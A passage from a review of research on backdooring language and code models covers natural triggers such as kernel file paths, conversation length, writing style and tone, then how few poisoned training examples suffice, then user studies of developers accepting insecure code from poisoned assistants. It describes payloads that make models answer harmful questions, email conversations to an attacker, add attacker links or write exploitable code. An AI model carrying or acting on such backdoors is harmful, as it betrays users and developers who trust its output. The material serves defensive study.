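The backdoored models lost some general ability. The abstract reports a loss of under 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, a larger set of basic Python problems, but the detailed results show bigger losses in most cases. The original model solved 85.4% of HumanEval and 90.5% of MBPP. The five backdoored versions scored 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower on HumanEval and 6.1 to 9.8 points lower on MBPP. A user comparing models by published scores might pass over one that had lost this much, unless it offered something else,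 such as code in the user's own style.

### The codebase

An attacker interested in one target could use the project itself as the trigger. Schuster and colleagues did this with small autocompleters in 2020, and the security company AISLE published a demonstration with much larger models in July 2026. That demonstration, Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, describes five models trained to repair security bugs. The models also added a line that prints a harmless message when they repaired files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A user supplies the trigger by asking for a repair to the kernel.

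The five models came from Alibaba (two), OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and ranged from 8 billion to 117 billion weights. Mada trained a LoRA adapter for each on a single graphics processor, which took 14 minutes for the smallest model and a few hours for the 32-billion-weight one. The training data also included the same bugs in other C programs and other operating systems, where the correct repair had no extra line. These examples taught the models to react to Linux specifically, rather than to any C code.

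Mada tested each model on 941 prompts. All five added the line on all 613 kernel prompts and on none of the other 328. They also repaired the original bug every time. The false trigger test was more demanding than Wu and Sang's, because 162 of those 328 prompts came from similar C projects and other operating systems.

The evidence that the models recognise unfamiliar kernel code is weaker than it looks. Mada had kept only four files out of the training data, and all 463 kernel prompts that used unfamiliar code drew on them. Mada describes success across nine parts of the kernel, but these files come from only four.

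The models may also have relied mainly on the file's path, which shows where the file belongs in the kernel. Mada says the models used both paths and coding style but reports no test that separates the two, such as giving them kernel code under an invented path. The two published examples are short functions with generic names and look more like made-up exercises than real kernel code. If the path alone is enough, the trigger works more like a fixed phrase than like recognition of the codebase. It would still work against kernel developers, since their tools normally include the path, but a defender could easily test for it by changing the path and comparing the answers.

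AISLE sells security products, and the post ends by promoting its platform to organisations worried about open-weight models. This gives the company a reason to stress how easy the attack is. The task was also simpler than a real attack because the models only had to learn one fixed line as the payload, whereas a hidden vulnerability would have to fit the surrounding code.

### The form and length of the conversation

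He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used users' instructions about the kind of answer they want, such as a word limit or a request for French, as backdoor triggers in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, later published at AAAI in 2025. They call these instructions "generation conditions", but the term does not refer to technical settings. The researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on many wordings of the same request so that the backdoor would respond to new wordings.

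One payload was to answer harmful questions that the model should refuse. When the trigger was a request for a short answer and 5% of the training examples contained the backdoor, the models complied in 84% to 94% of cases. Without the request, they complied less than 4% of the time. When 10% of the training examples contained the backdoor, the trigger's success rate rose to between 92% and 96%. Two earlier methods never exceeded a 57% success rate when He and colleagues tested them with equally varied wordings.

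This payload appears only if someone asks a harmful question, so it mainly helps people who want to misuse the model. The second payload from He and colleagues could affect anyone, since it made the models worse at mathematics or writing when the trigger appeared. But requests for short answers are so common that many users would soon run into the problem.

The length of an input can also be a trigger, whatever the text says. *MetaBackdoor* used this kind of trigger, which a model can detect because it receives a position for each token. When the payload was a wrong category for a news story or similar text, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on four open-weight models with about 4 to 7 billion weights.

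In a further test of what the model had learned, the researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to set off a backdoor with a threshold of 90, and changed only the tokens' positions. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Tripling the gaps between positions set off the backdoor every time, so the model was responding to how far apart the tokens seemed to be.

One model was supposed to reveal its hidden instructions when a prompt had 64 or more tokens, but it did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and reached 100% only at 67. Prompts just under the threshold would therefore sometimes trigger the backdoor.

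Length matters most for passive attackers because conversations get longer without the attacker doing anything. In one experiment, the payload was an instruction to a connected email program to send the conversation to the attacker. The model correctly produced it in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700 tokens, and 75% of those above 700, though the last figure comes from only 32 conversations. Whether the email would then be sent depends on whether the software asks the user first. These thresholds are low for programming work. A coding agent could pass 700 tokens by opening a single source file, so this backdoor would be active in nearly every session.

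### The tone of the text

Either kind of attacker can use writing style as a trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an active attacker who never uses the model directly. A company adopts the backdoored model to draft replies to customers, and the attacker sends the company a support ticket that includes a few sentences in the style of the Bible. The model then adds a link of the attacker's choice to its draft, which staff may send to customers or save as a template. The trigger consists of ordinary, grammatical sentences, but it is rare because few real customers write in this style.

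Wei and colleagues used general instructions to train four models with backdoors triggered by six writing styles, then tested them on 200 customer support tickets. The biblical style worked in 97% to 100% of cases, with false trigger rates of 1.0% to 2.5%. The legal-document style was much less precise. On Llama 3.1 it worked in 90% of cases, but the backdoor's link also appeared in 73.5% of replies to ordinary tickets.

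The same legal-style backdoor had a false trigger rate of 13% on prompts like those in its training data. The rate may be higher on support tickets because they resemble legal writing more than general instructions do. A backdoor activated by step-by-step wording had a similar rise on a DeepSeek model, from 6.5% to 36.5%. A false trigger rate that the attacker measures before release may therefore be badly wrong for users whose text differs from the attacker's test prompts.

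Liu and colleagues studied a passive attacker who contributes training data and relies on users' emotions to trigger the backdoor. They rewrote instructions in a hostile, cold, enthusiastic or humble tone, and trained four 7-billion-weight models to respond to that tone with a fixed sentence or a wrong category. Success rates were at least 98.25%, but both responses are much simpler than a flaw in working code.

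To check that tone was the trigger, Liu and colleagues removed the emotion from the rewritten instructions but kept their meaning, and the success rate fell to zero. When they kept the emotional wording and removed only capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji, the success rate still averaged 93%. However, neutral instructions with all three features triggered the backdoor 45% of the time on average, and those with only emoji did so 31% of the time, so a cheerful user who likes emoji could receive a payload meant for angry users. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that surface features alone cannot trigger the backdoor.

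### How often a trigger occurs

The table gives one set of results for each kind of trigger. The rates aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to teach a model a fixed sentence than a vulnerability that fits the surrounding program, and only some researchers tested near misses.

| Trigger | Who or what supplies it | Payload | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated year (Liu and colleagues) | The prompt, often through the operator's software | Fixed sentence | 99% | Not reported |
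| "I cannot write code" (Wu and Sang) | The user | Malicious script | Up to 100% | 0 of 164 |
| Yapf code style (Tran and colleagues) | The developer's formatter | Insecure code | 35–95% on relevant real scripts | 1–10% |
| Linux kernel (Mada) | The project | Harmless extra line | 100% | 0 of 328 |
| Request for a short answer (He and colleagues) | The user | Answers to harmful questions | 84–94% | Under 4% |
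| Length of conversation (*MetaBackdoor*) | Normal use | Email leaking the conversation | 75% above 700 tokens | 1% below 500 tokens |
| Biblical style (Wei and colleagues) | The attacker, through a support ticket | Link to a website | 97–100% | 1–2.5% |
| Emotional tone (Liu and colleagues) | The user | Fixed sentence | 99–100% | 0% on neutral text, 45% with capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji |

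In all these experiments, the researchers put the trigger into the test prompts themselves or selected prompts that contained it. None of them measured how often it occurs in people's real prompts. As the earlier example of a trigger in one of 1,000 prompts showed, that number strongly affects how many payloads reach the wrong people. If a share f of all prompts contains the trigger, then

Share of payloads that reach the intended targets = f × success rate ÷ (f × success rate + (1 − f) × false trigger rate).

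Tran and colleagues' input-validation model, for example, had a success rate of 46.8% and a false trigger rate of 1.4% on random real scripts. If 20% of its users' prompts contained Yapf-formatted code, 89% of the vulnerable functions would go to Yapf users. If only 2% did, the figure would be 41%, so most of the vulnerable functions would go to people the attacker hadn't chosen.

Some of these frequencies would be fairly easy to estimate. Many public projects include a file that names their formatter, so researchers could count how many use Yapf. The companies that run coding assistants could search their records for users who say they can't code. Estimating how often people write in an angry tone would be harder, because the answer depends on which messages the researcher counts as angry, and the model may classify them differently.

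An average over all users can also be misleading, because many natural triggers are concentrated in a few people's work. Most programmers never edit the Linux kernel, but a kernel developer might set off Mada's backdoor with every request. That developer would see the same unexplained line in repair after repair and could become suspicious within a day. A success rate of 100% may therefore be too high for an attacker who wants the backdoor to last. None of these experiments followed a backdoored model in use for long enough to test this.

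## Training experiments: how much poisoned data is enough

The researchers who tested these triggers could use as many poisoned examples as they liked, but an attacker who can only contribute to someone else's training set needs to know how few are enough. Researchers used to express this minimum as a share of the training data, which implies that poisoning gets harder as training sets grow. Experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share, at least when the trigger is rare.

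### The older assumption

Most of Wu and Sang's models learned the "I cannot write code" backdoor almost perfectly when 20% of the 17,997 training examples, or about 3,600, were poisoned. *MalInstructCoder* (2024), which also attacked models that write code, reported success rates of 76% to 86% with only 81 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of a similarly sized training set of about 16,200.

A poisoning rate of 20% is not always necessary. Wu and Sang's models may have needed more poisoned examples because the trigger sentence already strongly affected clean models, and training had to overcome that effect. But neither result shows whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset, because the two change together when the dataset's size is fixed. To separate them, researchers have to vary the dataset's size while keeping the number of poisoned examples the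 same.

The difference is largest in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses text mostly from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe earlier experiments in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of this text. Those experiments used the same amount of text for every size of model, whereas developers normally use more text for larger models. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, which is more than most attackers could plant.

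### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, and the two smallest sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the researchers trained every combination three times.

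Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so the model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful questions can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough for the attack to succeed.

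The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model trained at the standard ratio, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the larger one. It also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, especially with 500 documents.

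Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second payload. They took a published, half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its pretraining with poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

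The way the poisoned examples were spread out made some difference. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights after each one. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments towards the backdoor, and that putting the same examples into fewer batches produces fewer such adjustments.

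These results don't make 250 a universal threshold. The researchers tried no number between 100 and 250 in the main experiment, and Anthropic limits the finding in its summary to simple backdoors with low-stakes payloads. Gibberish and German are easy to recognise, and a model needs little understanding of the prompt to produce them. A model has to learn much more to insert a plausible vulnerability, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether that takes more examples.

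The experiments also didn't show that a backdoor from pretraining would reach users. Continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate. Training the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, reduced the rate almost to zero. Semgrep, a software security company, cites this research in its post *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) as evidence that limited poisoning during pretraining can produce persistent behaviour. The experiments give little support for persistence, although larger models and more realistic safety training might give a different result.

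### Why a rare trigger makes the number matter

A very simple model shows why extra clean data may do nothing to remove a backdoor. Suppose the model calculates

Output = w·x + v·t,

where x describes the ordinary content of the input, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training chooses the weights w and v that give the smallest squared error on the training examples. When t is 0, v has no effect on the output, so a million clean examples without the trigger place no limit on v. A single poisoned example can then set v to whatever value produces the attacker's chosen output.

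*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor linear models and a simple kind of two-layer neural network, even if the attacker doesn't know all of the training data. Large language models learn in many small steps, and each step on other text can shift the weights that the backdoor uses. This may be why 100 poisoned documents failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, even though no clean document was likely to contain the trigger.

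The calculation changes if clean examples contain the trigger too. Let β be the number of poisoned examples, each of which pushes the output by an amount Δ, and let m be the number of clean examples that contain the trigger and have ordinary answers. If w stays fixed, training minimises β(v − Δ)² + m·v², and the result is

v = Δ × β ÷ (β + m).

The backdoor's strength now depends on the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. Examples without the trigger still don't matter.

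The table applies this to 250 poisoned examples in datasets of three sizes. The last two columns assume that one in 1,000 clean examples contains the trigger.

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned share of the dataset | Clean examples with the trigger | Poisoned share of examples with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | About 10 | 96% |
| 1 million | 0.025% | About 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 million | 0.00025% | About 100,000 | 0.25% |

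If the trigger is a meaningless phrase that never occurs in clean data, the last column is 100% in every row and the second column hardly matters. If the trigger is something natural, such as a common formatting style, a larger dataset contains more clean examples that contradict the backdoor. The attacker would then need proportionally more poisoned examples, unless the model could distinguish them by some other feature.

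Real language models won't follow this formula exactly, but the exact-length trigger in *MetaBackdoor* weakened in the same way when the training data included clean examples of that length. Souly and colleagues used only rare phrases as triggers, so their finding applies most directly to active attackers and much less to passive ones, whose triggers have to occur naturally.

### The number needed in fine-tuning

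Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful questions when the trigger followed and refuse them otherwise. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate.

They ran a similar experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with a switch to German as the payload. The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

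To describe the small effect that remained, they fitted formulas to the results. For Llama, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the relationship is roughly

Success rate ≈ n^(−0.86^β).

For the success rate to stay the same as the dataset grows, 0.86^β × ln n must stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, which three or four more poisoned examples offset. The formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives about five. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could lead to a different formula, so these figures mainly indicate how weakly dataset size affected the success rate.

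The design of the Llama experiment made it more likely that the number of poisoned examples needed would stay constant. Every dataset contained one clean refusal of a harmful question for each poisoned example, and the rest of the clean data consisted of harmless questions. A developer who trains a model for safety might include far more refusals than an attacker could match with poisoned examples. Those refusals might weaken the backdoor more than harmless questions would because they concern the same kind of question as the poisoned examples, even though they don't contain the trigger either.

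The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the victim's choices, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in clean data had changed the number much less.

The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread throughout the Llama training. When they all came at the end, 100 were effective but 20 were not. When they came first and a long run of clean fine-tuning followed, the success rate fell almost to zero. An attacker who contributes data to someone else's project usually can't control the order of the data or how much clean fine-tuning follows.

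Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and then tested how precise the backdoor was. The model answered 96% of harmful questions that came with the trigger, 7% of those that came with a similar phrase, and none of those that came with neither.

This model answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 95% for the original Llama. The backdoor wasn't the cause, because a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without poison scored only 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to their training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions. A user who compared the backdoored model with the original would notice the difference but couldn't tell from the score that anyone had tampered with it.

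### Twenty poisoned functions

Wang and colleagues studied the same question in three code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, which they fine-tuned to summarise Java functions in plain language. The payload was a fixed false summary. Some companies use automatic summaries to help reviewers judge proposed changes, so a reassuring false summary might lead a reviewer to approve malicious code.

The experiments used three kinds of trigger. The fixed trigger was a single line of code that never runs, identical in every poisoned example. The template trigger was a similar line with a few randomly chosen parts. The generated trigger was a comment written by a language model, different each time.

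With 10,000 training examples, one poisoned example had no effect. In almost every combination of model and trigger, the attack's success rate rose from zero to over 80% between three and nine poisoned examples.

Wang and colleagues then put 20 poisoned examples into much larger datasets. They chose 20 because half of the code projects in their source dataset had supplied at least that many functions, so a single poisoned project could plausibly supply them. Their paper gives two versions of the result. The abstract reports that poisoning 20 of 454,451 examples successfully implants a backdoor, while the introduction reports a success rate above 80% with 20 in 300,000. Both are accurate, but they describe separate tests with very different results:

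| Trigger | Model | Success with 20 in 300,000 | Success with 20 in 454,451 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | CodeT5 | 82.9% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | CodeT5+ | 61.1% | 2.9% |
| Template | CodeT5 | 51.8% | 14.1% |
| Template | CodeT5+ | 10.3% | 0.2% |
| Generated | CodeT5 | Under 2% | 0% |
| Generated | CodeT5+ | 49% | 0.02% |

PLBART never produced the payload when trained on datasets of 100,000 examples or more. In the full dataset, 20 poisoned examples left a detectable backdoor, but the most successful one worked only about one time in seven. Quoting the larger dataset with the higher success rate combines results from two experiments.

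The table also shows that the number of poisoned examples isn't all that matters. Adding about 50% more clean data almost eliminated a backdoor that had worked 82.9% of the time. One likely reason is that 20 poisoned examples were close to the threshold, where small changes have large effects. The triggers also resembled ordinary code, so some of the clean data may have worked against them. Chance may have played a part too, since the template trigger's success rate on CodeT5 rose from 10% at 250,000 examples to 51.8% at 300,000, which more clean data cannot explain.

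The poisoning rate alone predicts success even less well. At a rate of 0.01%, one poisoned example in 10,000 had no effect, while 20 in 200,000 produced working backdoors with all three triggers in both CodeT5 models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the rate and the number of poisoned examples.

They also measured several other influences on success:

- **Batch size.** With ten poisoned examples in 10,000, average success fell from over 80% when the models processed one example at a time to under 5% with batches of 32.
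- **Token rarity.** Triggers containing rarer words tended to work more often and to cause fewer false triggers, but the correlations were mostly weak. Words that never occurred in the clean data did better, with success above the average in 17 of 18 tests.
- **Trigger length.** Adding six to ten words to the trigger worked better than adding one to five. With five poisoned examples, average success for CodeT5+ rose from 2.4% to 29.6%.
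- **Repetition.** Models that went through the data only one to three times usually learned little from so few examples. Too much repetition could also weaken the backdoor. With five poisoned examples, CodeT5+'s success rate with the fixed trigger fell from over 90% after four passes to about 25% after ten, probably because the model had memorised the individual functions.

The rarity results fit the explanation based on clean data, because a rare word has fewer ordinary uses that compete with the backdoor. They also suggest what a developer should look for in a training set, although some filters miss poisoned examples when there are so few of them.

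The batch-size result is harder to interpret. Over the same number of passes through the data, a model trained on 32 examples at a time gets about a thirty-second as many updates as one trained on single examples. Large batches may have weakened the backdoor because the models learned less overall. With batches of 32, PLBART's ordinary summaries became nearly useless, though the two CodeT5 models lost only a little quality. Wang and colleagues suggest larger batches as a precaution, but Souly and colleagues used batches of 32 for Llama and still installed a backdoor with a small number of poisoned examples.

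Wang and colleagues' experiments show that very low poisoning rates can matter in code models. They don't establish how many examples a realistic coding backdoor would need, because all three models are small by current standards and the payload was always the same sentence.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant as models grew, but the larger models also had more clean data. Two effects could therefore have cancelled out, with the extra clean data weakening the backdoor and the larger models learning it more easily. Larger models generally do learn more from each example. However, the 600-million and 2-billion-weight models gave similar results when their clean data varied fourfold, so over that range, at least, more clean data did little to weaken the backdoor.

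Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to data poisoning. In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, the larger models appeared to be less susceptible. The study tested cases where someone deliberately fine-tunes a model to be harmful, a developer selects data carelessly, or an attacker contaminates the data on purpose. Only the last case involved a hidden trigger, so the overall trend isn't evidence about backdoors alone.

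Wu and Sang's results also suggest that larger models are harder to poison, since their most resistant model was their largest, with 15 billion weights. But they compared only five models, which came from different developers and had different training data, and either difference could have made that model more resistant. Comparing sizes within one model family is more informative, and Bowen and colleagues did this for several families.

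Other experiments can't settle whether a model's size affects how much poisoned data is enough. Mada's five models differed widely in size, but all learned the Linux backdoor perfectly, so the results don't show whether size matters. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama 3.1 8B before it would answer harmful questions. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its fine-tuning service, so Souly and colleagues couldn't tell whether the reason was the model's size or the way the service trains it.

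In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, tested how few examples it takes to backdoor an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, which drew on reporting by The Register, Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned a model to use different JavaScript conventions, even when the prompt told it not to. After training on ten poisoned examples, a model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

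This payload matters most for coding assistants, but the published accounts omit almost all the details needed to compare the test with others. Digital Trends doesn't name the models or give their sizes, the success rate or the number of clean examples. If the training data consisted only of the ten examples, the poisoning rate was 100%. Semgrep's post of 10 July discusses the general danger of backdoors and doesn't describe the test.

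It is also unclear whether the model had a trigger. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight*, an Italian news report, quotes Paxton-Fear calling the result "a proper backdoor", but neither account describes what activated it. A model that writes vulnerable code for every request is easier to train than one that does so only under a particular condition, but also much easier for a tester to find.

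Even with those details, the test would provide little evidence about an attacker who can only contribute data. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning process, as a model's publisher does, and an attacker in that position can generate more poisoned examples if ten aren't enough. The low cost matters more than the number of examples, because almost anyone who can fine-tune a model could afford the attack.

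## User studies and agent tests: what happens when generated code is not checked

Dangerous code like the code Paxton-Fear's model wrote does no harm until a person or a coding agent runs it. Researchers have used laboratory experiments, surveys and the records of public software projects to study how often people stop bad code before it runs.

### A poisoned assistant in the laboratory

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh and colleagues (2023) gave professional programmers a secretly poisoned coding assistant. They first surveyed 238 people about completion tools, which continue the code a programmer is typing, and generation tools, which write a whole piece of code from an English description. Most respondents were computer science students in the United States, though 83% had done paid programming work.

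About half of the respondents (50.8%) trusted completion tools often or always, but only 12.2% trusted generation tools that often. Almost all their reasons were about whether the code worked, and only three people mentioned security. When Oh and colleagues showed them two short pieces of code, each with a security flaw, 8.4% found both flaws. Of those who answered a later email, 91.9% didn't know what a poisoning attack was.

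The laboratory study involved 30 developers from three companies, with ten years of programming experience on average. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned generation tool, and ten had no AI tool. Both tools ran inside a popular code editor and used a fine-tuned version of CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion weights. The trigger for each task was a term the task naturally called for, such as "sql query", so the developers supplied it themselves.

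They had three tasks:

- **Encryption.** The developers had to encrypt users' social security numbers. The tools suggested ECB, the weak mode that Schuster and colleagues had also used, and a key written directly into the program, where anyone who sees the code can read it.
- **Database query.** They had to look up students by their main subject. The tools suggested a query that was open to SQL injection.
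- **System command.** They had to find the internet address behind a domain name by running a system command. The tools suggested a setting that would let a malicious "domain name" run other commands too.

The table gives the share of developers whose finished code had each flaw. One developer without a tool failed the encryption task, so the first two figures in the last column are out of nine.

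| Flaw | Poisoned generation tool | Poisoned completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key fixed in the code | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the generation group, 33 of the 34 flaws came from the tool's suggestions. Most of these developers typed a short request, skimmed the answer and checked that it worked. In the completion group, only 13 of 24 flaws came from the tool. Those developers usually began by searching the web. Five pasted complete examples, which left the tool nothing to complete. Three others retyped what they found and often ignored the tool's suggestions.

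The survey respondents said they trusted generation tools less, yet the developers in the laboratory accepted far more bad code from such a tool. People's stated trust in a tool may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

Poisoning made no measurable difference in the database task. Nine of the ten developers who worked without a tool wrote a vulnerable query, so the poisoned tool could hardly have raised that rate. The tenth avoided the flaw by accident while trying to remove errors.

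A backdoor could make more difference in the other tasks because the web often led people to safe code. The encryption library's official documentation recommended a secure mode, and four developers started from the same web page, which also showed how to generate a random key. Most developers ran the system command with a function that is safe by default, and they never thought about the setting that would have made it dangerous. A backdoor of this kind helps an attacker most when programmers would otherwise have copied safe code, since it adds little when they already make the same mistake.

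### How much ten people per group can show

With groups of ten, the percentages are very rough. Seven vulnerable solutions out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and two out of ten with a rate from 3% to 56%.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the generation tool had no effect. This probability is about 1% for the encryption key, 0.5% for the encryption mode and 7% for the system command. The evidence is fairly strong for encryption but only suggestive for the system command. The two groups had equal results for the database query, but with only ten in each group, this can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

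Oh and colleagues report a much stronger overall result, with a probability below 0.05%. However, their test treats all 118 outcomes as independent, although each of the 30 developers contributed up to four. A developer who pastes in one suggestion without reading it will probably do the same with the next, so these outcomes contain less information than 118 outcomes from 118 developers would.

The study also had no group with an unpoisoned generation tool, so the difference between the first and last columns of the table combines the effect of poisoning with the effect of having a tool at all. An unpoisoned version of the same model might also have suggested ECB to some developers.

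### Security experts

Twelve of the 30 developers worked in cybersecurity, four in each group. Each developer could produce up to four flaws. With the generation tool, the cybersecurity experts produced 12 of a possible 16 flaws (75%), and the other developers produced 22 of 24 (92%). With the completion tool, the experts did worse than the others, producing 13 of 16 (81%) compared with 11 of 24 (46%).

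All six non-experts with the completion tool chose a secure encryption mode, while three of the four experts accepted ECB, which is insecure. The non-experts had copied safe examples from the web and were thinking only about whether the code worked; they didn't know more about encryption than the experts. The groups are too small to show that experts are more vulnerable, but there is no sign that expertise reliably protected participants.

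Most of the experts already knew about these attacks, and some guessed that the study was about security. One expert started with a secure encryption mode, then ran into an unrelated error. The completion tool suggested ECB, an insecure mode, and the expert accepted it without question, later saying there had been no time to make the code secure. Many of the experts also had little practical experience with encryption, since cybersecurity covers many specialities.

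This matters for Wu and Sang's idea of giving clean code to skilled users. If experts in a hurry accept familiar flaws as readily as other people do, an attacker has less reason to avoid targeting them. But an expert might still recognise the flaw later, which the study could not have shown because it ended when the developers handed in their code.

Only three people in the generation group avoided any of the flaws. One did the system command task without the tool, having noticed in an earlier task that starting with its suggestion made it hard to think of alternatives. Another blocked both kinds of injection but kept the fixed encryption key after trying a random one caused errors and time ran short. The third rejected two of the tool's suggestions because they doubted the code would work, but would have been happy to use a tool known to be reliable. A backdoored model that performs well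 on ordinary tasks would have removed that doubt.

These conditions differed from ordinary work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The developers may have taken less care than usual because the tasks weren't part of their jobs, and no colleague or security scanner checked the code afterwards. But the flaws were textbook mistakes that many scanners recognise, and an attacker could choose a flaw that is specific to the victim's program and harder to spot.

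### What an honest assistant does

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied an unpoisoned assistant that used OpenAI's Codex, an early code model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent. Of the 47 participants, most of them students, 33 had the assistant and 14 did not. Both groups could use the web. The researchers analysed five tasks.

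Participants with the assistant produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. The rates with and without the assistant were 21% and 43% for encrypting text, 3% and 21% for signing a message, 12% and 29% for restricting access to files, and 36% and 50% for a database entry. Results were mixed on the fifth task, which was in C. The assistant often answered it in the wrong language, and nobody copied its output directly.

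Perry and colleagues describe the overall difference as significant, but the evidence was weaker when they controlled for participants' experience and security training. In that analysis, the combined result across all five tasks had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the five tasks individually met the stricter threshold that applies when researchers test several results at once.

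The participants' confidence is more worrying for anyone relying on users to notice a backdoor. On every task, those with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure than those without it. Higher trust in the assistant also went with worse results. On the file access task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure ones.

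Security experience seemed to matter more here than in the poisoning study, at least on some tasks. For the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs into their solutions, while those with it copied 6.7%. For message signing, the figures were 15.0% and 16.7%. People often rejected several outputs before using one, so these figures are lower than the share of people who eventually accepted an output.

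The two studies also found very different error rates among people working without help. SQL injection flaws appeared in 7% of the unaided solutions in Perry and colleagues' study and 90% of those in Oh and colleagues' study. Perry and colleagues told participants that the problems were about security, while Oh and colleagues hid this. The studies also used different programming languages, and more than a quarter of the database solutions in Perry and colleagues' study were too incomplete or unclear for the researchers to judge their security.

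### Warnings and instructions

A warning might help if people overlook security because nobody mentions it. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* with 76 freelance developers who had to write password-storage code. A website should store only a hash of each password, computed with a slow function so that someone who steals the hashes can't quickly guess the passwords. In three of the four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an old and very fast hash function.

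Reminders about security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions and official password guidelines all made developers more aware of the problem. Even so, 32% of those warned about insecure AI suggestions accepted a weak one because they wrongly believed it was secure, and many were confident in that belief.

The 32% figure shows that telling people to be careful isn't enough when they can't recognise the flaw. It doesn't measure how many people the notice helped, because some developers would have rejected MD5 without it. The manipulated assistant was also a milder test than a well-made backdoor, since anyone can look up MD5's bad reputation.

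In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, a related study using assistants that had not been poisoned, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) had 80 freelancers and 21 students write code to store passwords. Some were told to store the passwords securely, some to use AI, and some both or neither. Clear security instructions worked well, but without them participants often neglected security. In an experiment from before AI assistants were common, no student stored passwords securely without an explicit instruction.

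The security instruction significantly improved the freelancers' solutions, and using AI did not weaken this effect. Freelancers who used AI while focusing on security scored higher than those who didn't use AI. Modern assistants can evidently write code that stores passwords safely, and will do so when asked.

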